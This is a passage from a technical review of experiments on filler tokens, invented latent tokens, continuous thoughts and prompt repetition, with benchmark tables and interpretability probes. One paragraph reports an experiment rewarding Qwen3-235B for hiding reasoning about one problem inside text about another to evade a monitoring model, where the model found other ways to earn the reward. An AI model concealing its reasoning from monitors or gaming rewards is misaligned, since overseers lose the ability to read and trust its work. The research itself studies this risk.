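Ramji and colleagues first train the model on sequences of a question, a written chain of thought, a string of invented tokens (random at first) and the answer, in that order. They let the invented tokens attend to the written chain but block the answer from doing so. The chain can help the answer only through the invented tokens, so the model learns to store useful information in them. Next, the model writes invented tokens from the question alone and trains on them together with the correct answer.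 After three rounds of both steps, reinforcement learning rewards token strings that lead to good answers, as judged by another language model.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% with this method and used 144 tokens per problem, including the visible answer. After similar training on written reasoning, it scored 92.6% with 1,671 tokens. A version finetuned with pause tokens scored 78.6%. The model scored 82.4% before finetuning, but it wrote about 1,200 tokens per problem, so the lower score with pause tokens doesn't mean that they made direct answers worse.

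The savings shrink on harder problems. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, the model used 3,438 tokens per problem. At most 128 of those could be invented tokens, so over 3,300 were ordinary text, where much of the reasoning may have happened.

Ramji and colleagues ran several tests of whether the invented tokens carry information. Shuffling the tokens cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, and keeping only the first 32 cut it to 84.6%. Both changes give the model strings unlike those it trained on, which could account for some of the drop. Varying the vocabulary size gave stronger evidence, because the method is close to pause tokens when there is only one invented token, and accuracy rose as the vocabulary grew to 64 before it leveled off or fell. A string of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 64 can carry up to 128 × 6 = 768 bits, whereas a row of identical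 pauses conveys information only through its length, about 7 bits.

### Continuous thoughts

Hao and colleagues' method, Coconut, trains an ordinary transformer to reason without tokens. The result is a latent-reasoning model, which feeds its top layer's output vector back in as the next input. They call each such vector a continuous thought. Unlike a filler dot, which adds only parallel computation, a continuous thought also adds sequential steps.

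GPT-2 first learned to write out full solutions. In later stages of training, vectors called continuous thoughts replaced the first written step, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remained. Each stage penalized only errors in the remaining text, so the vectors had to hold whatever the model needed to continue. For GSM8k, the final model used six continuous thoughts per problem.

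The most useful part of the experiment is the controls, which went through the same stages with pauses or nothing in place of the deleted steps. Hao and colleagues built ProsQA, a logic task in which the model has to follow a chain of statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus".

| What stands between question and answer | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (direct answer) | 16.5 | 76.7 |
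| Nothing, after staged training | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Pauses, after staged training | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Continuous thoughts, after staged training | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 77.5 |

On GSM8k, staged training alone added 5.1 points over direct answers. Pauses added another 2.5, and replacing the pauses with continuous thoughts added 10 more. The recovered share was 0.29 with pauses and 0.67 with continuous thoughts. Both setups had the same number of extra positions, so the difference comes from passing results from one position to the next.

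On ProsQA, nearly the whole gain came from staged training, and continuous thoughts beat pauses by less than half a point. Hao and colleagues still cite ProsQA as evidence that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once. In one example, the model favored one branch after the first thought (probability 0.33) and a different one after the second (0.87). They compare this to a search that explores several paths before settling on one.

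Later tests make it doubtful that the answers depend on any such search. In *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), researchers removed the continuous thoughts from trained GPT-2 and three sizes of SmolLM2, and at most 1.0% of the ProsQA predictions changed. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) also found that disturbing the thoughts had little effect, and concluded that they act mainly as placeholders. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) proposes the version with pauses as a standard control. If that version shows the same internal patterns, the patterns are not evidence that the model uses the vectors it feeds back.

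Adding more continuous thoughts doesn't reliably help either. Hao and colleagues saw steady gains on GSM8k as they increased the number of thoughts per written step from zero to two. But *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that accuracy stayed between 31% and 33% as the total number of thoughts rose from 6 to 21.

When invented tokens and continuous thoughts work, they carry information without words, which distinguishes them from both readable reasoning and blank filler. An invented token or a fed-back vector depends on the problem and carries a result to the next step, whereas a filler dot is the same for every problem. Ramji and colleagues' 90.8% and Coconut's 34.1% therefore suggest that content can help a model even when no person can read it, but they are not evidence that a model can reason over blanks.

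Both methods also relied on readable reasoning during training. Without the staged curriculum, Coconut scored 14.4% on GSM8k, below the score for answering directly. With reinforcement learning alone, Ramji and colleagues' model scored 82.0% on MATH-500, no better than before training. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a curriculum that instead changes the mix of training data from stage to stage.

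### Training a large model to use filler

Several recent large models perform slightly better with filler, even though they weren't trained to use it. Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen this ability in Qwen3-235B, which shows it only in some settings, by using reinforcement learning on four-digit multiplication. They let the model choose filler from lists such as numbers, colors and fruits, and rewarded it only for correct answers. Training updated the weights only through the answer tokens, so filler use could increase only by making correct answers more likely.

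After about 30 training steps, the model's filler was mostly colors, fruits and the NATO alphabet (alpha, bravo, charlie). Its multiplication accuracy without solved examples in the prompt also rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. But the improvement didn't depend on filler. In a test on 10,000 problems after training, accuracy was 73.62% with random numbers as filler and 73.19% without filler, a difference well within chance. When the model wrote the random numbers itself, accuracy was 73.30%.

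In a separate comparison of filler types after training, the largest gain was 2.0 points, from counting filler. This is weak evidence of a lasting benefit, because counting was the best of many types and other types that had helped before training hurt performance afterward.

Training a model to imitate another model's use of filler didn't work either. Baherwani and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, which does benefit from filler, write filler and answers for arithmetic problems, then finetuned Qwen3-235B on them. They varied the type of filler, the choice of problems, and whether the model trained on the whole output or only on the answers. Accuracy rose each time, but it rose just as much without filler. This is unsurprising, since whatever Opus 4.5 computes over the filler stays in its layers and doesn't appear in the text Qwen was trained on.

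They also tested whether the model could hide work on one problem inside readable reasoning about another. It received two maths questions at once, with rewards that encouraged it to move its reasoning about the second into the text about the first while avoiding detection by a monitoring model. It learned to earn the reward in other ways. In one version, it wrote empty reasoning for the first question and got 96.5% of the second questions right. Deleting the empty text lowered accuracy to 94.4%, but putting a single random token in its place restored it. The model needed a token in that position as a cue, but the content made no difference.

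These failures don't show that a large model can't learn to use filler. Rewarding only final answers is close to the dots-only training that left Pfau and colleagues' model at 71%, and copying another model's filler gives no more guidance about what to compute at each position. Four-digit multiplication includes 16 products of single digits that can be computed in parallel. Baherwani and colleagues did not try mixing examples with these products written out into the training data, although similar help made the dots work in 3SUM.

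## Filler text given to models that were never trained to use it

Ordinary text rarely has a row of dots between a question and its answer, so language models have little chance to learn to use the dots. Consistent with this, filler did not help the models tested in two early experiments, published in 2022 and 2023. Some newer models do benefit from filler, but much less than from written reasoning, and the gains depend on the model, the task and the prompt.

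### The early null results

Besides dots and reasoning placed after the answer, Wei and colleagues tried solved examples with only the equation for each problem before the answer. LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, got these percentages right on four sets of maths word problems:

| Text in the examples | GSM8k | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct answer) | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
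| Dots | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Reasoning after the answer | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 |
| Equation only | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Full chain of thought | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |

The dots scored slightly below direct answers on every set, so they recovered none of the points that a full chain of thought added. They are most usefully compared with the equation, because there were as many dots as characters in the equation. On SVAMP the equation recovered 5.6 of the 7.2 points that a full chain of thought added, a share of 0.78, and on ASDiv the share was 0.89. The equation's content accounts for the difference between it and the dots, although several dots may form a single token, which would give the dots fewer tokens than the equation.

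The equation did not help on GSM8k, where the problems take more steps. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the second 20 minutes. LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, which confuses minutes with points, and then got the sum wrong. When it wrote out the reasoning, it found 4 × 1.25 = 5 points for the second period and 9 in total. A short text with content helps only if the model can produce the right content without first writing out the steps that lead to it.

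The equation for the cafeteria problem, 23 − 20 + 6, has about a dozen characters, so a dozen dots would have replaced it, while a full chain of thought is several times as long. Wei and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence about longer filler, which Lanham and colleagues tested a year later. They replaced the reasoning of their 175-billion-parameter model with tokens made of a space and three periods. For each question they tried lengths from zero up to the longest of 100 sampled chains of thought, in steps of five tokens. Accuracy did not rise on any of eight multiple-choice tasks, and with long filler it dropped slightly on two. They suggest that such sequences were too unlike the model's training text.

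Most of the evidence for that null result comes from one of the eight tasks, AQuA, a set of algebra problems on which a full chain of thought added about 15 points. On the other seven, a full chain of thought added less than 5 points or lowered the score, so there was hardly any gain for the filler to recover.

### Counting to 300 before answering

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt found that filler text clearly helped newer models. The experiment needed maths problems that the models had not memorized. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80–90% of the problems in several well-known competition sets without reasoning, and its success was unrelated to their difficulty, which strongly suggests that it had seen the answers. Greenblatt therefore used 907 problems from other sources, about 600 from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school competition, and most of the rest from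 Hungarian high-school contests. One problem is to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 = 105).

Each prompt contained ten solved examples and an instruction to reply with only a number. Greenblatt followed the problem with either the numbers from 1 to N, labeled "Filler", or more copies of the problem. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also started the reply with "Answer:". This technique, called prefilling, leaves the model no room to reason in writing. Most other companies' interfaces didn't allow prefilling, so for those models Greenblatt put "Answer:" at the end of the user's message.

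Counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score from 45.2% to 51.0%, a net gain of about 53 problems. Greenblatt compared the two conditions problem by problem with a paired t-test, so that variation in the problems' difficulty would not obscure the effect. If the filler had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 4 times in 10 million. Giving the model five copies of the problem produced nearly the same score, so repetition, like filler, recovered about 13% of the gain from written reasoning.

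Lengthening the filler recovers little more of the gain from reasoning. The score was 49.0% when counting to 30, 50.5% to 100, 51.5% to 1,000 and 50.2% to 3,000. Even the best of these recovers only 14% of the gain. Extra filler seems to stop helping within a few hundred tokens.

Greenblatt also tested whether the prompt's wording affected accuracy. The default prompt included filler "to give you extra space to process the problem before answering". Accuracy was 50.4% without that explanation and 51.1% when the numbers were described as "distractor tokens". When the prompt mentioned filler but contained none, accuracy was 45.8%, almost the same as for direct answers, so mentioning filler had almost no effect on its own. The kind of filler made little difference either. Accuracy was 50% with rows of dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum (printers' dummy text).

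These checks leave open whether the filler itself acts as a cue that makes the model more careful. Baherwani and colleagues tested this by giving Opus 4.5 four-digit multiplications with the word "pause" repeated either before or after the question. A general cue should help in either place, but the model can compute something about the question only at positions after it. Accuracy was 71.8% with no filler, 73.4% with the pauses before the question and 80.7% with the pauses after it. On nested arithmetic, the same filler lowered accuracy by 1.6 points when it came before the question and raised it by 6.7 points when it came after.

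Greenblatt's second problem set consisted of generated arithmetic such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means divide and round down. Opus 4.5 solved 46.8% of these directly and 58.7% after counting to 100, a larger gain than on the competition problems. It isn't obvious why width should help here, since five of the six operations in this example must happen in sequence and only 77 − −56 can run alongside them. The extra positions may help within an operation, since the digit products in a multiplication don't depend on one another, or they may let the model repeat an unreliable calculation. Greenblatt leaves open whether filler helps with anything other than arithmetic, because the competition problems also contain a lot of arithmetic.

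### Models that gain and models that don't

Greenblatt ran a shorter comparison on 17 models. For arithmetic, it used either filler (counting to 100) or repetition (ten copies of the problem). For the competition problems, the filler was counting to 300 and the repetition was five copies. The table gives the percentage correct for eight of the models. Gemini 3 Pro has two direct scores on the competition problems because the baselines for filler and repetition differed.

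| Model | Arithmetic, direct | With filler | Repeated | Competition, direct | With filler | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 | 46.1 / 47.1 | 53.3 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 13.5 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.3 |
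| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 19.2 | 18.4 | 19.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 |

At the 5% significance level, filler raised arithmetic scores for five of the 17 models and competition scores for eight. Repetition raised arithmetic scores for eight models and competition scores for ten. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gained from neither, which fits the null results of 2022 and 2023. But a model's age doesn't fully explain whether it gains, since GPT-5.1 gained nothing, while repetition raised the much older Claude Opus 3's competition score from 19.2% to 21.9%.

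Greenblatt interprets the pattern as a threshold: once a model is capable enough, repetition lets it solve problems that would take a strong high-school student about 1.3 times as long as those it can solve without repetition. This gain stays roughly constant as models improve. The gain from filler grows more gradually and levels off at the same size. Opus 4.5 estimated the solving times, so the 1.3 figure is rough.

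Gemini 3 Pro doesn't fit this pattern. Filler cut its arithmetic score from 53.2% to 31.8%, although repeating the problem raised that score to 68.3% and filler helped on the competition problems. A list of numbers right after an arithmetic expression may interfere with the model's calculation. But Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model in the same family, gained 10.7 points on very similar problems when Baherwani and colleagues had it count to 100. They put the numbers at the start of the model's reply, whereas Greenblatt put them in the user's message, which may explain the different results.

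Averaging over models would hide most of these differences. Across all 17 models, filler raised arithmetic accuracy by an average of only 1.4 points, and repetition raised it by 4.6. The filler average is low because Gemini 3 Pro's loss cancels much of what the other models gained. A reader who saw only the averages could conclude that filler has practically no effect and repetition a modest one.

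### Seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani and colleagues compared 13 models and confirmed several of Greenblatt's results. With ten solved examples and counting to 100 as filler, Opus 4.5 gained 11.2 points on nested arithmetic, close to Greenblatt's 11.9, and 10.0 on four-digit multiplication. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 8.7 and 4.8 points on the same two tasks. Three open-weight models improved on multiplication but not on nested arithmetic: DeepSeek V3.2 by 7.3 points, Llama 4 Maverick by 5.7 and GLM-4.7 by 4.3. GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B showed no clear gain on either task. With 1,000 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so I would not rely on any single change of 2 or 3 points. Filler also helps on other tasks. For example, Brauer and colleagues found gains in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on adding two recalled facts.

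The largest gain in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 61.7% to 91.7% on nested arithmetic, is also the least reliable. Its interface doesn't allow prefilling, so nothing prevents the model from writing out its reasoning before it answers. Baherwani and colleagues discarded the outputs in which it did so. When they asked it to write out the counting, about 90% of its outputs contained reasoning, so the 91.7% covers only the few that remained, probably on easier problems. Results for Opus 4.5 suggest the size of this bias. Without prefilling, it reasoned in 61% of its outputs and scored 67.4% on the rest. With prefilling, it almost never reasoned and scored 57–58%. Like Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 don't allow prefilling.

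The 17 kinds of filler included counting, prime numbers, the digits of pi, animals, US states, the word "pause" and random tokens. Each kind used the same sequence for every problem. Nearly all of them helped Opus 4.5 and none hurt it, which is roughly what we would expect if the benefit came from the extra positions and depended little on the words in them. Random tokens, however, helped with nested arithmetic but not with multiplication.

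Filler's effect on Qwen3-235B depended far more on the task and the prompt. All 17 kinds of filler helped the model count the variables in a short piece of code, but none helped with nested arithmetic, where it solved only about a tenth of the problems without filler. On multiplication, the effect depended on how many solved examples the prompt contained. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered accuracy with no examples but raised it with ten. Across the 17 kinds, the worse the results were without examples, the better they tended to be with ten.

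Extra computation alone cannot produce this reversal, because the number of added positions stayed the same. The filler probably also acts as a cue. In a prompt without examples, it is one of the few hints about what sort of text should come next, whereas ten solved examples make that clear. This would explain why the kinds of filler differed less once there were examples. With about 100 filler tokens, the standard deviation of their effects fell from 5.2 points to 1.2. Cueing doesn't explain why the ranking reversed, though the average benefit with ten examples was below one point at this length.

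The way a provider runs a model can affect its accuracy as much as filler does. Baherwani and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B, without filler, solved 90.6% of the multiplications on their own machines and 99.3% of the same problems through a commercial service. Adding counting as filler changed the commercial service's score by 0.1 percentage points. When two experiments on the same model differ by a few points, the cause may be something other than the prompt.

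### Small models without examples

Other results seem to contradict the idea of a capability threshold. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) tested open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, without giving them solved examples. They inserted from 16 to 8,192 spaces, periods, dashes or similar characters just before the word "Answer:". The smallest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, gained the most, up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-32B gained steadily but much less, and the 14-billion-parameter version gained very little. Jang and colleagues conclude that the added positions make up for a small model's limited capacity.

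I doubt that this is the main reason. The 12.4-point figure is the best result from six characters at many lengths, and the best of many noisy results tends to overstate the effect. The researchers scored the multiple-choice tasks by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A to D, so a change in a small model's bias toward certain letters can move its score without any better reasoning. Greenblatt's prompts included ten solved examples, which should reduce that kind of error, and the weak models in those tests gained little or nothing from filler.

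Adding more than 1,024 characters of filler reduced these models' accuracy to between 20% and 30% in almost every case, about what guessing among four options would give. Putting the filler after "Answer:" instead of before it sharply lowered scores on maths problems. Jang and colleagues point out that after a long row of spaces, a model is likely to predict another space.

These experiments may disagree for several reasons. The models in the two early experiments could not use filler, and neither could several later ones under Greenblatt's prompt. On tasks where reasoning adds little, there is little improvement for filler to recover. A prompt without solved examples makes it hard to separate any effect of computation from effects on format. The early null results may still be correct, but they apply only to the models that Wei, Lanham and their colleagues tested.

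### Reading the question again

Repeating the question helps more models than adding filler does, and more reliably. The gain could come from the added positions or from better access to the question, since every position in the second copy can attend to all of the first. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*.

In February and March 2025, researchers tested seven commercial and open-weight models, asking them not to reason. Repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never significantly worsened them. The significance threshold was a lenient 10%, but chance would produce only a handful of improvements at that level. Padding the prompt with periods to the length of a repeated prompt didn't help.

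The padding result is limited evidence about why repetition works. The models tested included GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, and Greenblatt found that filler didn't help GPT-4o and helped DeepSeek V3 slightly at most. If a model can't use blank positions, padding won't help it, whatever the reason repetition does.

Better evidence comes from multiple-choice prompts in which Leviathan and colleagues put the question either before or after the answer options. Repeating the prompt adds the same number of positions in both cases, but it helped more when the options came first. Without repetition, the model reads those options before it has seen the question. The difference in benefit therefore has to come from the model's access to the question when it reads the options again.

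In one of their made-up tasks, the prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. If the prompt appears only once, the model reads the whole list before it learns which name it needs. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3%. Filler text has not produced a gain close to that size in any model that wasn't trained to use it.

If a second copy of the prompt helps because its tokens can attend to the whole prompt, repeating only part of the prompt should sometimes be enough and sometimes be useless. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports that repeating just the question neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets. This makes sense where a passage comes before the question, because the only copy of the passage still can't attend to the question. *PARTREP* (2026) starts from the same explanation and uses a small network to pick out the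 informative parts of a prompt, then repeats only those. Repeating a quarter of the prompt raises the attention computation to about 1.6 times that of the original, compared with 4 times for a full copy.

Access to the whole problem doesn't explain all of the gain from repeating it, though. Every word in the second copy can already attend to the whole problem, so the third and later copies mostly add positions. In Greenblatt's full series on arithmetic, Opus 4.5 scored 46.2% with one copy, 55.1% with two, 58.5% with three and 60.4% with ten. About 9 of the 14 points gained came with the second copy, and 5 came with later copies. Leviathan and colleagues likewise found that three copies often did much better than two on their list tasks.

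For Opus 4.5, added computation may account for most of the gain. Counting to 100 provides no information about the problem, yet it added 11.9 points on arithmetic, compared with 13.0 for ten copies of the problem. GPT-5.2, by contrast, gained 1.2 points from filler and 8.3 from repetition. Repetition may help by giving the model better access to the problem, but it may also make the added computation more effective. A position that starts from the number 77 already contains something to calculate with, while at a position that starts from a dot, the model must first retrieve it. Adding filler after a repeated problem would help separate these explanations, since gains from two independent sources should add up.

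Written reasoning seems to provide much of the benefit of repeating the prompt. When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt gave 5 significant improvements, 1 loss and 22 ties. Their explanation is that a chain of thought often begins by restating parts of the question. Some of the gain from a chain of thought may therefore come from sentences that only restate the problem, which the model can then process with the whole question in view.

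## What happens inside a model at the filler positions

Filler may raise accuracy because the model works on the problem at the filler's positions. Alternatively, extra tokens may change the model's state in some general way, whatever the problem is. The two explanations predict different results when researchers move, block or replace the filler:

| Test | If the model works on the problem at the filler | If extra tokens cause a general shift |
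|---|---|---|
| Put the filler before the question | No gain, since filler there can't attend to the question | A gain remains |
| Block the filler from attending to the question | The gain disappears | The gain remains |
| Replace the filler's stored contents with those from another problem | The answer moves toward the other problem's answer | The answer does not move toward it |
| Change the model's internal values directly, without filler | No similar gain | A similar gain |

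Pfau and colleagues trained a small model to use filler dots and found information about the problem at those positions. For large models without such training, some tests suggest that the model works on the problem at the filler positions, while others suggest that the filler causes a general shift in the model.

### Four tasks with hidden steps

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks in which the model must find at least one value not stated in the prompt, so they knew to look for such values at the filler positions. They gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open-weight models, five solved examples containing filler and told them to answer immediately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without filler and with a favorable amount of it.

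| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54 → 72 | – |
| Two facts added | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Letter of a recalled name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | bec = 50; cad = 2 × bec − 21; what is 2 × cad − 29? | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

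Filler helped most on the equations, which also include variables that the model doesn't need. Kimi K2 received a slightly easier version of the equations. Filler before the question produced no gain, which is evidence against a purely general shift.

The choice of filler still mattered. On one-fact addition, accuracy was about 10 points lower when the filler numbers or letters were scrambled than when they were in their usual order. An irregular sequence may disrupt the model's work on the problem, or accuracy may drop just because such a sequence is unusual before an answer.

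Filler can still help a model trained to reason in writing. When Brauer and colleagues suppressed the usual reasoning of Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, filler improved its score on the equations from 31% to 46%. The model also improved when it wrote the filler itself, from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots.

### From the question through the filler to the answer

Each position divides its attention among itself and earlier positions, in shares that add up to 100%. These shares show where a position could be getting its information. Without filler, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 puts at most 15.8% of its attention on the question, at layer 40. Most of the rest goes to the instructions and the solved examples.

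With filler, the question's share of attention at that layer drops to 3–4%, while the filler receives 13% with 10 dots and 18% with 100. In the middle layers, the filler positions give 5–12% of their attention to the question, and later dots attend to earlier ones. Information can therefore travel from the question to the filler and then to the answer.

Jang and colleagues also found that filler tokens in smaller models sometimes attend to the question or the answer options. But attention shares don't show what information a position receives or whether the answer depends on it. A general shift would also involve some attention to the filler.

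### Reading a layer's vector as if it were the output

A model normally converts its top layer's vector into a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector from an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what that vector represents. If the highest-scoring number at a dot is 74, the vector there probably represents 74, even though the model never writes it.

The method assumes that every layer represents information in the same way, and often gives meaningless results in early layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens to correct for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It estimates how a change in one layer affects the model's later output on average. When Brauer and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with the Jacobian lens, each value was most readable at the same layer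 and position as before, and the accuracies differed by at most 2 points.

In the two-fact addition problems with ten dots that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the first number was easiest to read at the label "Filler:", just before the dots, where it was the top-scoring number in 78.7% of problems. The second number was easiest to read at one of the dots (57.8%), and the sum at the answer position (88.5%). The result for the sum is weak evidence about the filler, because it comes from a layer near the output, where the model is about to produce the sum anyway.

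When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were still readable at the filler positions, but the sum was among the two top-ranked numbers in only 2.0% of problems, compared with 21.7% when it answered correctly. The model had recalled the two facts but failed to add them. On questions about capital cities, by contrast, the capital's name was harder to read when the answer was wrong, so the model had sometimes failed to recall it.

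In the equations example, the intermediate values are 50, 100, 79 and 158, and the answer is 129. Brauer and colleagues pooled the readouts from all the dots and found the third value (79 in the example) among the top five numbers in 94.8% of problems, and the fourth (158) in 85.6%. When they compared each readout with the values from a different problem, the match rate was about 1%. A shift that is the same for every problem can't explain why the numbers read from the dots match the particular problem being solved.

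However, the lens doesn't show where the model computed these numbers. The model could compute 79 while reading the definition of cad and later copy the result to a dot through attention. It can't compute 158 until it has read the request for twice cad, so that step has to happen at the last few tokens of the question or after them.

### The same steps over dots and in writing

Brauer and colleagues also compared direct answers, 25 dots and written reasoning on the equations task, using DeepSeek V3 and 500 problems per condition. In a direct answer, the values appear at the answer position, with the earlier steps in lower layers and the final answer near the top. With dots, they follow the same layer order but are spread over many positions. In written reasoning, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it.

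We would expect this pattern from the difference between width and serial depth. If a value first appears at a dot in layer 45, only the layers above 45 can use it, but if the model writes the value out, every layer can use it. The dots seem to give the model more room for the computation it already does in a direct answer, while writing lets it start each step again from the first layer.

As with Greenblatt's nested arithmetic, it's unclear why filler positions would help when the steps depend on one another. DeepSeek V3 solves 31% of the problems without filler, so the calculation's four steps evidently fit into its roughly 60 layers. The extra positions may help it keep 79 separate from the values of variables it doesn't need.

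The comparison averages over problems, so values that seem to spread across the dots could partly reflect different problems using different dots. Brauer and colleagues describe it as a visual comparison on one task, and don't claim that the two conditions use different algorithms. The lens also misses anything that doesn't correspond to a word or number in the vocabulary.

The result for written reasoning also follows partly from the method. The logit lens tends to show what the model is about to output, so a number will appear just before the model writes it, whether or not the model uses it afterwards. The timing is more informative, because if the model had solved the whole problem before it began to write, 158 should have been readable well before the model wrote it.

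### Swapping the filler's contents between problems

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on what the filler positions contain by copying the keys and values stored there from one problem to another. For example, the target problem might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 35 + 93 = 128, and the donor problem for Elizabeth I's age at death plus 93, which is 69 + 93 = 162. They run the model on both problems, copy the donor's keys and values at the filler positions into the target's run, and let the model answer. The target's question stays in place, so only the filler positions contain information about Elizabeth.

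They ranked all possible next tokens by probability and recorded how far the donor's answer moved up in that ranking. The two problems in each two-fact pair share one number and differ in the other.

| Task | Rank of the donor's answer before | Rank after | Model gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number, 100 dots | 96 | 11 | 13% |
| System of equations, 100 dots | 236 | 15 | 6.4% |
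| Two facts, first number differs, 50 dots | 88 | 18 | 7.4% |
| Two facts, second number differs, 50 dots | 90 | about 32 | 2.8% |

If the transplant only disturbed the model in a general way, it wouldn't favor the donor's answer over other wrong ones. The filler therefore carries information about the particular problem, and that information affects the answer.

The two-fact test also shows which filler positions hold the information. In the pairs that differ in the first number, the logit lens had found that number at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Transplanting only those 12 moved the donor's answer up 65 places, compared with 70 for all 53. Transplanting the other 41 moved it up 12 places and never made the model give the donor's answer. This supports the logit lens, since the positions where it finds the number are the ones that matter most for the answer.

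Even so, the model seldom gives the donor's answer. On the equations, the transplant changed the answer in 34.7% of cases, but about four-fifths of the new answers weren't the donor's. The answer position can still attend to the target's question, and the model may combine that question with the transplant into a number that is right for neither problem. DeepSeek V3 also solves 54% of the one-fact problems without any filler, so it often has another way to reach the answer. When the donor's answer was correct and the target's was wrong, the model gave the donor's answer more often, in 22% of cases.

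### Filler that cannot attend to the question

Baherwani and colleagues found more ambiguous evidence in Qwen3-235B. They first had the model count the variables in a short piece of code. Animal names helped a lot as filler and Fibonacci numbers helped little, so they copied vectors from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, a method known as activation patching. They then measured how much of the accuracy gap this closed, where 1 means all of it.

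Patching the whole filler span closed 95% of the gap at layer 0, 114% at layer 30 and 40% at layer 60. From layer 70 upward, it slightly lowered accuracy. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit begins in the early layers. However, a vector at layer 0 contains little except the token's identity, so patching there is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names, which would close the gap whatever the reason animal names help.

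The decline in higher layers is more informative. A patch at layer 30 closed the whole gap, but a patch at layer 70, which can affect only what later positions take from the filler above that layer, didn't help. The answer therefore seems to depend on what later positions take from the filler between about layers 30 and 70. The experiment doesn't show whether they take partial results or a general cue, because it compares two kinds of filler, whereas the transplants compare two problems.

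Baherwani and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer from the average vector over the filler. At layer 75, the probes were right 70.0% of the time with animal names and 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing. A probe trained without filler reached 56.0%. The vectors for the more helpful filler thus contained more information about the answer, although the model may not use everything a probe can find.

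Their masking experiments on four-digit multiplication favor a general shift. These experiments blocked attention to earlier text from the filler but not from the answer position. In a prompt without solved examples, accuracy was 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with counting as filler, and 60.7% with the filler's attention blocked.

In another set of runs, counting as filler raised accuracy from 42.1% to 50.4%, and accuracy was still 49.5% when the filler couldn't attend to the question. The result also held when the prompt included ten solved examples and the filler was random numbers. Accuracy then rose from 63.9% to 67.0%, and it was 67.5% when the filler couldn't attend to the question.

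The exact size of these gains is uncertain because the two baselines without examples, 57.3% and 42.1%, appear to come from the same setup yet differ by more than any of the gains. But in each comparison, nearly all of the gain remained with the block in place.

### Meaningless tokens before the question

Blank tokens could help by diluting attention, even if they carry no information about the problem. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) develop this explanation in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* for tokens such as a row of slashes, which they place between the general instructions and the question. Their models then write out a solution, whereas the models in the filler experiments answer immediately.

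Because attention shares must add up to 100%, the slashes reduce the shares of the other tokens. If the slashes take 10% of a later token's attention, the contribution that token receives from the rest of the text shrinks to 90% of its former size. The slashes also add a small contribution, which is similar for every token because the slashes are all alike. Shi and colleagues measured the effect in the first layer and found fewer internal values, or activations, close to zero and more large ones. They suggest that this strengthens digits, operators and conjunctions, which have more near-zero activations than other tokens.

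They tested the idea by leaving out the slashes and pushing some near-zero activations in the first layer away from zero by random amounts. Two models got these percentages right on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME:

| Model and test | Unchanged | Slashes | Activations changed directly |
|---|---|---|---|
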